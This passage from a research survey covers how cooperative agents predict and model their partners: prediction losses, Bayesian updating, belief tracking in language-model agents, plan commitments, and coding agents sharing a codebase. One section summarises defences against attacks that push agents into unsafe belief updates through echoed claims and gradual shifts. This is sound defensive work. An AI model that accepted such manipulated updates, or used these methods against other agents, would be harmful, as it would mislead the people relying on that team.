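The trained agent thus gained about half of what it could have gained from knowing its partner's next action and intention. When paired with GPT-5.4, it also outscored the untrained model by 17.3 points on average, although it had trained only with Qwen3-8B. Training to describe the partner in words improved predictions almost as much but raised scores far less. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that a description in words tends to commit the agent to one guess, while vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

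Prediction losses have also helped agents that learn the task at the same time. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports an average improvement of 16% with about 8% more training time. Predicting motion helped more than predicting rewards, which largely duplicated an estimate the agents were already learning. In *MAWAM* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects together, removing the loss for predicting future video cut success from 78% to 47% on one task and from 100% to 94% on another. That loss covers the whole scene, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting partners.

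In other tasks, the same idea did not help or did harm. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that predicting partners' actions helped when agents depended closely on one another, but had little effect in a cooperative version of *Pong* and made results worse in some runs, possibly because following the ball matters more there than following the partner. In the survival game used in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents trained with an extra loss for predicting other players did worse in almost all cases.

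Better information about partners doesn't always help either. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gave agents their partners' true actions. The average return rose from 8.10 to 9.01 with unfamiliar partners but fell from 2.57 to −0.45 on unfamiliar layouts, where the agents apparently had a more basic problem than mispredicting their partners.

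### Weighting errors by their cost

The main objection to these losses is that they penalise every error, including those that affect no decision. Sivakumaran and colleagues give the example of two chefs in a crowded kitchen. Each needs to know whether the other is about to use a shared tool, but not what the other wants for breakfast tomorrow. A model with limited capacity may get worse at predicting tool use if it must also learn to predict breakfast preferences. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025) found a similar problem. As agents used information about more of their partners, success rose at first, but beyond a certain number of partners the extra information was redundant and interfered with decisions.

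Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the partner at the doorway waits 90% of the time, and the robot can use one of two partner models. Going is worth 7 points and waiting is worth 1. The robot goes if the predicted probability that the partner will wait is above 0.75.

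| Predicted probability of waiting | Expected squared error | Expected log loss | Robot's action | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 | Goes | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.130 | 0.441 | Waits | 6 |

A developer who chose by log loss would pick the model that loses 6 points per meeting. But if a collision scored −170 points instead of −20, the threshold for going would be 0.95. A robot using the model that predicts 0.99 would then go through the door at an expected loss of 9 points, while one using the model that predicts 0.70 would lose nothing.

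The obvious reply to the objection is to weight errors by their cost. At the doorway, this means charging the robot 30 points if it goes and the partner goes too, 10 if both wait, and nothing otherwise. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show how this relates to the usual losses. Each loss amounts to an assumption about the threshold for acting:

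- 0/1 loss assumes a threshold of 0.5, as if both errors were equally costly.
- Squared error gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1.
- Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one error is far more costly than the other.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for a threshold c as 2 for squared error and 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss. If the robot predicts 0.9 and the partner goes, the robot makes the wrong choice at every threshold below 0.9 and incurs a penalty of c at each. Adding up the weighted penalties gives 0.81 for squared error and 2.30 for log loss, as in the first table.

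Flores and colleagues propose that developers who know the threshold only roughly average over its plausible range. If a collision at the doorway yields between −20 and −50 points, the threshold lies between 0.75 and 0.86. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 then receive the same score, because the robot waits in both cases.

Cost weighting has its own disadvantages. The developers must know roughly how much harm each error does, and in a long task this can depend on which other errors happen at the same time, as it did in Hanabi. Training a model for a narrow range of thresholds also doesn't reward accuracy outside that range, so the model may become unreliable if the harm from errors changes. And if predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 count as equally good, the score doesn't show that a model is improving until its predictions reach the range that matters. Developers could train with log loss or squared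 error and use the cost-weighted score to choose between the finished models.

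## Updating beliefs about a partner

An agent that scores its hypotheses about a partner still needs to decide how far one surprising action should shift its predictions, and the standard way to do this is Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a *prior*, the probability the agent gives each type of partner before an observation, and produces a *posterior*, the probability afterward. To get a type's posterior, the agent multiplies that type's prior by the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as observed. It then divides by the sum of these products over all types, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

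### Two types of partner at the doorway

Suppose the robot at the doorway considers two types of partner. A yielding partner waits 90% of the time, and a pressing partner waits 20% of the time. The robot starts with a prior of 0.9 that its partner is yielding.

1. It predicts that the partner will wait with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so it goes.
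2. The partner goes too, and they collide. A yielding partner goes 10% of the time and a pressing one 80%, so the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
3. The posterior of yielding is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08) = 0.53.
4. The predicted chance of waiting is now 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.2 = 0.57, so the robot waits next time.

After the collision, the partner is still more likely to be the yielding type. A robot that planned only for the most likely type would therefore go again, while one that averages over both types waits.

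How quickly the robot learns depends on its prior. It goes as long as its probability of yielding is above 0.79.

| Prior of yielding | After the partner goes once | After it goes twice | Collisions before the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never stops going |

Each time the partner goes, the odds of yielding fall to an eighth, so a prior ten times as confident takes about one more collision to overcome. With a prior of 1, the pressing type has probability 0, and no multiplication can raise it. (Hedge follows the same rule if it uses log loss and a learning rate of 1.)

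*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives conditions under which this kind of updating works. If the partner's type is among the hypotheses, has a nonzero prior and never changes, the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate. The agent may still never find out which type it faces. In one of the paper's examples, both types cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent stops, one type retaliates forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once retaliation has begun, the two types behave identically, so the agent predicts correctly but gets no further evidence about the type.

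The prior can also have lasting effects after the agent has learned the type. Albrecht and colleagues tested this in 78 small two-player games, 21 of which had one outcome that both players liked best. They gave an agent ten candidate types, including the right one, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. The agent often identified the type within three to five rounds, but its payoffs could still depend on the prior much later, because different priors had led to different opening moves and the other player had reacted to them. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect by letting the agent find ways to repair a bad start, but sometimes increased it by revealing differences between the types that changed the agent's opening moves.

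### Partners that change type

The guarantee requires the partner's type to stay fixed. If the type changes after a long record, beliefs updated by Bayes' rule adjust slowly. For example, if the partner at the doorway waits ten times in a row and then becomes pressing, the partner has to go eight times in a row before the robot waits.

The rule can fail completely when types never vary their behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that switches at random between a type that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. Once the agent has seen both actions, the rule gives each type probability 0, because neither type ever chooses both.

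They consider adding up the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions, rather than multiplying them. For the partner that switches between A and B, the sums correctly give each type a probability of one half. But this rule is guaranteed to work only if the types eventually stop acting randomly and stop choosing the same actions as one another. At the doorway, with equal priors and a partner that is always yielding, the probability of yielding would settle at about 0.76, just below the level at which the robot goes. The robot would keep waiting and get 1 point per meeting on average instead of 7.

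A less drastic remedy is to keep multiplying but allow for a small chance that the partner has changed. If the robot assumes a 5% chance of a switch between meetings, the probability it assigns to the partner being a yielding one never exceeds 0.95 before a meeting, however often the partner has waited. One collision then makes the robot wait, but it also waits after a yielding partner goes once by chance.

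### Tracking a partner's current skill

Goel and colleagues built a Bayesian agent that can interrupt its own skills. Because a partner in a kitchen changes what it is doing every few seconds, the agent estimates which of six skills the partner is currently carrying out instead of classifying the partner once. The six skills are preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, dealing with plates, assembling a burrito, serving, and passing things on.

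1. The agent counts the skills it thinks the partner has completed in this episode, adds 1 to each count, and turns the results into a prior. If the partner has prepared rice three times and washed a plate once, rice gets 4/10, plates get 2/10 and each other skill gets 1/10.
2. For each skill, it works out how likely the partner's latest move would be. It doesn't have the partner's movement program, so it uses its own.
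3. Before updating, it multiplies the probabilities of the partner's recent moves under the skill it currently thinks most likely. If the product is below 0.04, it registers a contradiction.
4. It updates the probabilities of all six skills by Bayes' rule, using at most the last ten steps.
5. When the partner visibly completes a skill, the agent adds it to the counts and starts again from the new prior.

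The agent starts again to allow for the partner changing skills. Evidence that the partner was preparing rice counts against the next skill only through the prior, and adding 1 to each count ensures that no skill has probability 0. However, the counts don't record order, so the agent can't distinguish a partner that always washes a plate after preparing rice from one that does the two in random order.

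A language model with the six probabilities in its prompt chooses the agent's own skill from a list of 27. It normally chooses only when the previous skill ends. It chooses earlier after a contradiction only if the estimate was confident and stable and the agent hasn't just interrupted itself. These conditions matter because the product in step 3 shrinks with every move, even if the estimate is right. Ten moves that each had a probability of 0.7 give a product of 0.028, which counts as a contradiction.

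Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 trained partners in three groups. Each group had two tasks, and each of its four partners had learned a different combination of seeking out or avoiding them. The table shows average scores on two kitchen layouts. The language-model agents ran GPT-4o. GAMMA and TALENTS are agents trained to play this game with unfamiliar partners.

| Layout | Tasks that partners sought or avoided | *Hypothetical Minds* | ProAgent | Bayesian agent | Better of GAMMA and TALENTS |
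|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plating and washing | 608 | 732 | 1,533 | 1,212 |
| Open | Chopping and cooking rice | 369 | 388 | 337 | 398 |
| Open | Fetching mushrooms and rice | 480 | 549 | 1,420 | 1,101 |
| Ring | Plating and washing | 388 | 313 | 663 | 1,124 |
| Ring | Chopping and cooking rice | 188 | 161 | 231 | 935 |
| Ring | Fetching mushrooms and rice | 275 | 271 | 506 | 1,237 |

The Bayesian agent did better than the other two language-model agents in five of the six settings, but the trained agents were ahead in four. On a third layout, Forced Coordination, the Bayesian agent scored 9 to 18, while the trained agents scored 34 to 64. Goel and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the language model's choice of skills.

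The agent recovered from surprises more often than ProAgent. On the Open layout, it chose a skill that complemented the partner's within three steps of a contradiction 66% of the time, compared with 39% for ProAgent. It duplicated the partner's skill 15% of the time, compared with 30% for ProAgent. These figures depend on a fixed list of which skills complement each other. Under this list, duplicating the partner's skill always counts as a mistake, even when the kitchen needs two portions of rice.

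The belief seems to have been more useful for deciding when to replan than as information in the prompt. On the Open layout, with partners that had preferences about plating and washing, an agent that used its belief only to interrupt itself scored 1,405. One with the belief only in its prompt scored 1,190, and one with neither scored 1,080. But the full agent's advantage over the version that couldn't interrupt itself was statistically clear in only two of seven comparisons, both on the Open layout.

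In a separate test, the partners could adapt too. On the Open layout, the Bayesian agent scored 720 with a copy of itself and 1,917 with TALENTS. ProAgent did just as well with TALENTS (1,934), so a partner that adapts well may make up for an agent that doesn't. This was not true on the Ring layout, where the Bayesian agent scored 1,792 with TALENTS and ProAgent only 721.

### When the true type is missing

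The six skills were written by hand, and the agent can only choose among them. If a partner does something else, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the six, because it only compares hypotheses with one another. The update can rule out all six only if every one of them gives an observed action probability 0.

Suppose the partner at the doorway goes at the first meeting, waits at the second, and keeps alternating. The robot still considers only the yielding and pressing types, with a prior of 0.9 on yielding. It collides with the partner at the first and third meetings, and both wait at the second and fourth. From then on the robot always waits. After 20 meetings, it is 97% sure that the partner is the pressing type, which waits only 20% of the time, although the partner has waited at half of the meetings.

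The robot is nearly certain of a false belief, but its action is reasonable. Waiting earns 5 points per meeting on average, the most any fixed choice can earn with this partner. A robot that considered the hypothesis that its partner takes turns could earn 10.

Albrecht and colleagues studied when an agent can complete a task despite having wrong hypotheses about its partner. In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the task is complete as soon as the agent makes the same choice as the partner. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that the partner always chooses right and that it repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right at the second step, so the agent completes the task by then regardless of which it believes. If its only hypothesis is that the partner repeats the sequence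 right, left, the agent chooses the opposite of the partner every time and never finishes.

A set of hypotheses about the partner is called *critical* if it can trap the agent into repeating actions that it wrongly expects to complete the task, when other actions would complete it. One remedy is to include a hypothesis that learns the partner's behaviour from observation. As this hypothesis becomes more accurate, the agent assigns it more probability and eventually changes its actions.

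Albrecht and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by comparing the agent with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type. If the two move between corresponding situations with the same probabilities, they have the same chance of completing the task within any given number of steps. This holds even if the agent's predictions don't match the partner's behaviour. Software can check the condition, but someone must supply a description of the true partner. The check is therefore more useful for testing hypotheses against expected partners than for dealing with a completely unfamiliar one.

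While working with an unfamiliar partner, an agent can instead test whether its best hypothesis fits the data at all. A partner of the pressing type, which waits 20% of the time, has about a 0.3% chance of waiting at least ten times out of 20, so after seeing ten waits the robot could reject that type without having a better one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a more general test. It combines several measures of fit and learns during the interaction how much they would vary if the hypothesis were true. They report high accuracy with little computation. However, Albrecht notes in slides that the test doesn't probe specific aspects of a hypothesis, so the agent may learn that its partner model is wrong without learning which part to change.

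### Beliefs written in words

Language-model agents can describe their beliefs about a partner in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of types. An early example is *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), in which three GPT-4 agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Each agent had wire cutters in only two of the three colours, so it needed the others for some bombs. The agents could exchange messages, but their prompts had room for only the last two rounds of history.

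In one version, each agent also kept a written description of what it believed about the rooms and bombs, and updated it every round. The agents defused every bomb with or without the written beliefs, but the average number of rounds fell from 28.3 to 12.3 with them, and the share of actions that the rules allowed rose from 72% to 86%. The agents also correctly answered 80.1% of questions about what their partners knew, up from 60.0%. These figures are rough because each version had only three trials, and part of the gain must have come from having a longer memory.

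The description covered the world but left out the partners, and Li, Chong and colleagues suggested storing beliefs about other agents' knowledge as a next step. They also saw false beliefs spread through messages. In one case, an agent announced that it was going to a room it couldn't reach, which could lead its partners to assume it knew what was there.

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes CoBel-World, a system that stores beliefs as short statements in a fixed format, at two levels. If the agent Alice sees her partner Bob holding a banana, she stores that he is holding it. If Bob tells her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she stores that Bob believes the apple is there. Keeping the levels separate lets Alice plan around what Bob believes, even when she knows he is wrong.

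The agents first agree on which kinds of statement they will use. After that, each agent repeats the following steps:

1. It updates its own beliefs from what it sees and hears, and its beliefs about its partner from the partner's messages.
2. It predicts how the world may change and makes a plan.
3. It predicts what its partner believes and works out what the partner will probably do.
4. If their beliefs differ or their plans conflict, it sends a message. Otherwise, it usually just acts.

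Like a Bayesian filter, the system alternates between prediction and correction, but a language model does both steps by reasoning in words rather than calculating probabilities.

Pairs of agents worked on two sets of household tasks. With GPT-4o, they delivered 85.1% of the objects in a transport task, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier system. In the other set, they needed 52 steps instead of 60 when they received a list of the objects in the room, and 71 instead of 99 when they saw the room through a camera. Across the models tested, the agents used 64–79% fewer tokens for messages than the strongest earlier system. This saving doesn't account for the extra reasoning needed to keep the beliefs up to date.

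Most of the benefit came from updating and predicting beliefs. When agents did neither, their average rose from 52 steps to 68, while replacing the fixed format with ordinary sentences raised it only to 55. The method also helped when only one agent used it. In the transport task, two agents from the earlier system delivered 63% of the objects, a mixed pair delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%.

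The paper's failure logs include Alice's misread message, which left an agent with a false belief about the bed. In another log, Bob had to predict where his partner would go. The language model predicted that she would explore the kitchen, reasoning that kitchens usually contain food. According to the researchers, nothing in the task made food more likely to be there, so the model had invented a prior. But they also describe the simulator as placing objects where they would plausibly be found, so the assumption may have been better than they suggest. In a third log, Bob announced a plan to put a loaf of bread into an orange. A partner that stored this as his plan would predict an action he couldn't carry out.

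An invented prior does little damage if the agent drops it after finding an empty kitchen. Bayes' rule specifies how much such an observation should count, but a belief written as a plain statement has no probability attached, so whether it changes depends on how the language model responds to the prompt. The model may keep a false statement despite the evidence, as if its prior were 1, or drop a true one because of a single misread message.

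### Stored errors that look like evidence

A false belief becomes harder to remove once it has been copied. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can store an early error as an assumption and later mistake it for confirmation. The agent may find the error in its own notes or hear it from a partner it told earlier.

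Suppose robot A doesn't know whether robot C is yielding or pressing and gives each type a probability of 0.5. A then receives a report that C is yielding, and such reports are right three times out of four. The probability of yielding rises to 0.75, which is too low for A to go first at the doorway. A passes the report on to robot B, and B later tells A that C is yielding. If A treats this as a second, independent report, the probability rises to 0.9, and A goes. Hearing it a third time would raise the probability to 0.96. But there was only one report, so the probability should have stayed at 0.75.

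Li, Wang and colleagues propose making belief updates auditable, so that software can check what changed, on what evidence, and where the evidence came from. A language model may only propose an update. The software then does the following:

1. It traces the evidence to its original sources. Several messages that go back to the same source count as one.
2. It checks whether the evidence supports the claim and rates its quality.
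3. It accepts the update, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it. While an update is on hold, the agent can't act on it or pass it on.
4. It records the decision and compares the total change in a belief over time with the total evidence, so that many small steps can't add up to an unjustified conclusion.

In the example, the first step would identify B's message as a copy of the original report and keep the probability at 0.75.

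The rule for reducing updates seems less suited to learning about partners. It limits each change in the strength of a belief to

η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r),

where η sets the overall scale, Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and r measures signs of manipulation, such as urgency or emotional pressure. The more uncertain the agent is, the less it may learn from one observation. Bayes' rule does the opposite. In the doorway example, one collision lowered a prior of 0.9 by 0.37 but a prior of 0.99 by only 0.06. Taken literally, the formula would stop an agent with complete uncertainty (u = 1) from learning anything about a new partner.

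Li, Wang and colleagues have tested prototypes only as a defence against deception and attacks. In the test closest to the problem of repeated errors, a GPT-4o-mini agent received a series of updates over four rounds. Some of them repeated claims from a single source or shifted a belief gradually. For each defence, the table shows how many of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe update and how many of 219 harmless updates it wrongly blocked.

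| Defence | Unsafe updates | Harmless updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that rates sources | 20 | 10 |
| Auditing without source tracing or history | 74 | 0 |
| Full auditing | 0 | 0 |

Source tracing and the history of changes thus accounted for the whole improvement, although the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The attacks were also designed to exploit the weaknesses that these two checks address. In another test, full auditing stopped all 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, but so did a simple list of trusted tools.

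None of these tests involved cooperating agents that predict one another, so it isn't known whether auditing would make partner models more accurate or teams more successful. Auditing would also miss at least one error in the CoBel-World logs, the false belief about the bed. That belief came from a genuine message by a trustworthy partner, so tracing its source would reveal no problem. The software would have to detect that the message didn't support the claim. Li, Wang and colleagues leave how accurately the language model extracts claims to a separate evaluation.

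## Sharing plans and checking commitments instead of guessing

An agent with better ways of checking, scoring and updating its predictions is still guessing what its partner will do next. *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, published in October 2026, compares guessing with two simpler kinds of help: seeing what the partner is doing now and sharing knowledge about objects.

### Seeing, sharing and predicting

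In the experiment, a robot and a simulated human, both run by the same language model, do household chores such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. They know the layout of the home but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages. The researchers could add three things:

- Seeing the partner: while both agents are in the same room, each one's prompt includes what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple.
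- Sharing object knowledge: when the agents are in the same room, each learns everything the other knows about where objects are, but not who moved them.
- Predicting: before choosing its own action, each agent writes down what it expects its partner to do next.

They tested all eight combinations with four models, on 1,000 tasks each.

Seeing the partner mainly prevented wasted work. Unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions with DeepSeek V3.2, and also fell with the other three models. Sharing object knowledge mainly saved time, shortening tasks by 23% with DeepSeek and 25% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while the success rate hardly changed. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, sharing alone lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%, perhaps because the model couldn't tell which changes its partner had made.

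Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The table shows the results for DeepSeek. The last column gives how often the robot and the human correctly predicted the type of action, such as picking up or opening.

| Information available | Success without / with predicting | Simulator steps without / with predicting | Correct action type, robot / human |
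|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% / 75.2% | 3,857 / 5,486 | 27.9% / 31.2% |
| Shared object knowledge | 82.2% / 75.6% | 2,951 / 4,249 | 37.1% / 42.6% |
| Partner's current action | 83.6% / 78.4% | 3,112 / 3,927 | 43.8% / 48.4% |
| Both | 82.4% / 80.0% | 2,794 / 3,551 | 49.0% / 54.7% |

As DeepSeek's predictions improved, the loss from making them shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. One would expect this if the agents acted on predictions below the break-even accuracy. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted action types more accurately, at about 55% with both kinds of information, and still lost 4.7 points.

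The scoring behind these accuracies was also lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it named what the partner was already doing. When only the partner's next action counted, accuracy fell by more than a third on average, and the best result was about 35%. Even with complete knowledge of the home, the two Llama models got the type of the next action wrong more than half the time.

The researchers suspect that agents commit too early to their predictions. An agent that expects its partner to deal with the plates may leave them, and if the partner leaves them too, the task fails. Predicting reduced unnecessary rearrangements in 11 of the 16 combinations, which fits this explanation. However, the prediction prompts were also longer and described the partner's possible actions, so predicting may not be responsible for the whole loss. The researchers also ran each combination only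 once.

### Announced plans and a limit on changing them

An agent that sees only its partner's current action still has to guess what the partner will do several steps later. The partner can instead make a *commitment*, a statement of its future actions that others use to make their own plans. Engineers have long used a strict form of commitment to control groups of vehicles.

*Model predictive control* applies short forecasts and frequent replanning to machines such as vehicles. Dunbar and Murray (2006), in *Distributed receding horizon control for multi-vehicle formation stabilization*, extended this to vehicles that must move into a formation. The vehicles repeat these steps:

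1. Each vehicle sends its neighbours the rest of its current plan, with a short extension at the end.
2. All vehicles make new plans at the same moment, each assuming that its neighbours will follow the plans they sent.
3. At every point, a vehicle's new plan may differ from the one it sent by at most δ²κ, where δ is the time between updates and κ is a constant.
4. Each vehicle follows its new plan for δ seconds.

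The limit in step 3 is needed because vehicles plan around their neighbours' announced paths while the neighbours are replacing those paths. It lets the designers know in advance how far off any such prediction can be. Dunbar and Murray prove that the vehicles will then get close to the formation and stay there, as long as updates are frequent enough and the vehicles move exactly as their models predict.

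This makes the vehicles less flexible. A plan covering T seconds goes through T/δ updates, so by the end of that time a vehicle can be at most (T/δ) × δ²κ = Tδκ away from where its first plan would have put it. The table shows this limit for a six-second plan if κ is 1 and only position counts.

| Time between updates | Largest change per update | Largest total change after 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
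| 1 s | 1 m | 6 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 3 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.01 m | 0.6 m |

More frequent updates make each vehicle easier to predict but tie it more closely to its first plan. Raising κ doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because the proof then requires more frequent updates.

The first plan may also be poor. When the vehicles start, they have no announcements to rely on, so each assumes that its neighbours won't steer or accelerate. Later plans must stay close to the ones based on this guess. Dunbar and Murray note that vehicles that respond sluggishly at first will probably continue to do so.

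The limit may be stricter than most tasks need. In Dunbar and Murray's simulations, vehicles converged well even without it. *A Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Road-Following Formation Control* (2016) leaves it out because it can stop cars from reacting quickly to unexpected changes. Its system instead keeps the cars far apart and treats the minimum distance as a strong preference, not an absolute rule. According to the paper, though, the limit is needed when a vehicle has several good manoeuvres to choose from. This resembles the doorway, where a robot could switch from one good plan to another just as its partner adapts to the first.

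Dunbar and Murray's proof doesn't cover collisions, but *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) gives one that does. If the agents' plans are compatible at the start, each agent can fall back on the rest of its previous plan at the next update, so it always has a collision-free option. This also holds for agents that have just come within range of each other, because until then their plans kept them in separate areas.

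### Messages between coding agents

A vehicle's controller enforces the limit on changing an announced plan, but nothing forces coding agents to keep the promises they make in a chat, and in CooperBench they broke some. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) compared messages with other ways of coordinating.

Their benchmark pairs two requests that come from different developers but affect the same code. In *contradictory* tasks, the obvious solutions clash, but a careful programmer could satisfy both. In *complementary* tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together, for instance by using the same function name. A pair succeeds only if the combined code meets both requests. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted by price, relative to one agent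 given both requests.

| Strategy | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that a partner exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
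| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

On contradictory tasks, handing over finished code worked far better than sending ordinary messages. Each solved task took about 2.2 times as many tokens as a single-agent run when agents handed over code, and 7.1 times as many when they sent messages. Three open-weight models, each tested in two agent frameworks, showed a similar pattern.

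The messages were mostly relevant. In 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks and 74% of those about complementary ones, the agents reached a concrete agreement, such as a function name or who would edit which code. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

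Agents did much better when they also knew their partner's request. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory tasks, they named an owner for the disputed code, and conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, and those without one 29%. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, so some of this success came from one agent working alone rather than from teamwork.

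A hand-over removes most of the guessing because the second agent can read the first one's code, but the second agent may still overwrite that code. On contradictory tasks, it did so in 23% of hand-overs. Showing agents the edit history doubled the overall rate from 15% to 30%. Agents that saw who had made a change often treated it as a failed attempt at their own task, while agents without the history sometimes built on it as if it had always been there.

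### Checking finished code against recorded agreements

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, replace messages with written agreements that software can check. The acronym stands for Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, and it works like this:

1. A lead agent divides a project into modules and gives each module one owner.
2. The owner records a *contract* for the parts that partners will use, stating what each part is called, how to call it and what it returns.
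3. The software turns the contract into a stub, a placeholder with the right names but no working code. Partners can write code that uses the stub before the owner has finished.
4. When the owner submits its module, the software compares it with the contract without running it, and rejects it if the two clearly disagree.
5. If the owner changes the contract, the software notifies every partner that has registered as depending on the changed part. They can't finish their own work until they have read the new version.

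This could have helped the CooperBench pair with the renamed function, although adapting the code would still have been up to the partner. Agents can also record findings about the code, which the software shows to partners when they open the relevant file.

Xue and colleagues tested the system with five models on three benchmarks, in which agents build a whole software project from a description. With AECP, teams of three workers passed an average of 52% of the hidden tests, compared with 47% for a single agent. Teams that used ordinary messages did worse than a single agent, passing about 41%. A third design, in which workers kept separate copies and a manager merged them, reached about 48%. AECP was faster than the other two team designs, by 16.5% and 24.9%, but used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

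In one set of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the checking software found at least one broken contract in 54% of tasks. But it checks only the form of the code, so a function with the right name and return type passes even if it calculates the wrong number. It is unclear how much of the higher score came from the contracts, because the teams with ordinary messages also lacked the shared findings.

A team isn't always worth using, since a single agent scored highest and finished fastest on the easiest projects. When Xue and colleagues let the lead agent choose the team size, it assigned only one worker to 39 of 104 projects. Average time fell by 19% compared with always using three workers, and the average score stayed the same.

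### Permission to edit before work starts

AECP detects a broken contract after the code is written, whereas *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tries to prevent conflicts beforehand. Each agent declares which parts of the code it will change and which it might have to change. A program with fixed rules, not a language model, compares the declarations. Agents whose changes don't overlap can work in parallel, while the others take turns.

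The system has two versions. The static one reserves everything an agent has declared it will or might change. The dynamic one reserves only the definite changes. When an agent first tries to make a possible change, the program checks whether the edit now conflicts with a partner's work and allows it if there is no conflict. It blocks any edit the agent hasn't declared.

In a larger trial, Nikolaev used 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, which labels half of those pairs as conflicting. One DeepSeek model wrote all the declarations and another wrote the code, with three runs per pair. The time is an estimate because the trial didn't run agents simultaneously.

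| Method | Both features work | Conflicting pairs | Other pairs | Runs in which agents took turns | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always parallel | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 134 s |
| Static version | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% | 188 s |
| Dynamic version | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 172 s |
| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% | 181 s |

The static version more than doubled the success rate, but only by making nearly every agent wait. A rule that agents always take turns did just as well without any declarations, at about a quarter of the cost per run. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 30 pairs come from only seven tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 10 to 60 points.

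The dynamic version was better at distinguishing conflicting pairs from the others. It made agents take turns in 67% of runs with conflicting pairs and 13% of the rest. But it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to make an undeclared edit. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it, and 15 of the edits were within ten lines of a declared part. Of the 44 runs it didn't stop, 20 succeeded.

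Better declarations might not save much time here. Suppose a method recognised every conflicting pair and made only those agents take turns. If both kinds of pair take equally long, the average would be about (134 + 181)/2 = 158 seconds, or 13% less than if everyone took turns. The saving could be much larger with more agents, since the last agent in a queue of ten waits for nine others.

### Separate scopes and a merge order

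Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planning program uses a list of the files each agent will change and the interfaces it relies on to assign each agent its own files. It also orders the merges so that an agent that changes an interface merges before those that use it. The benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this approach with no coordination and with a system that warns agents when a partner's edits might affect them.

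The combined code worked in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. Warnings worked when agents acted one after another, but arrived too late when they acted at the same time. The scripted agents always followed the plan, so these scenarios show only what happens if agents comply.

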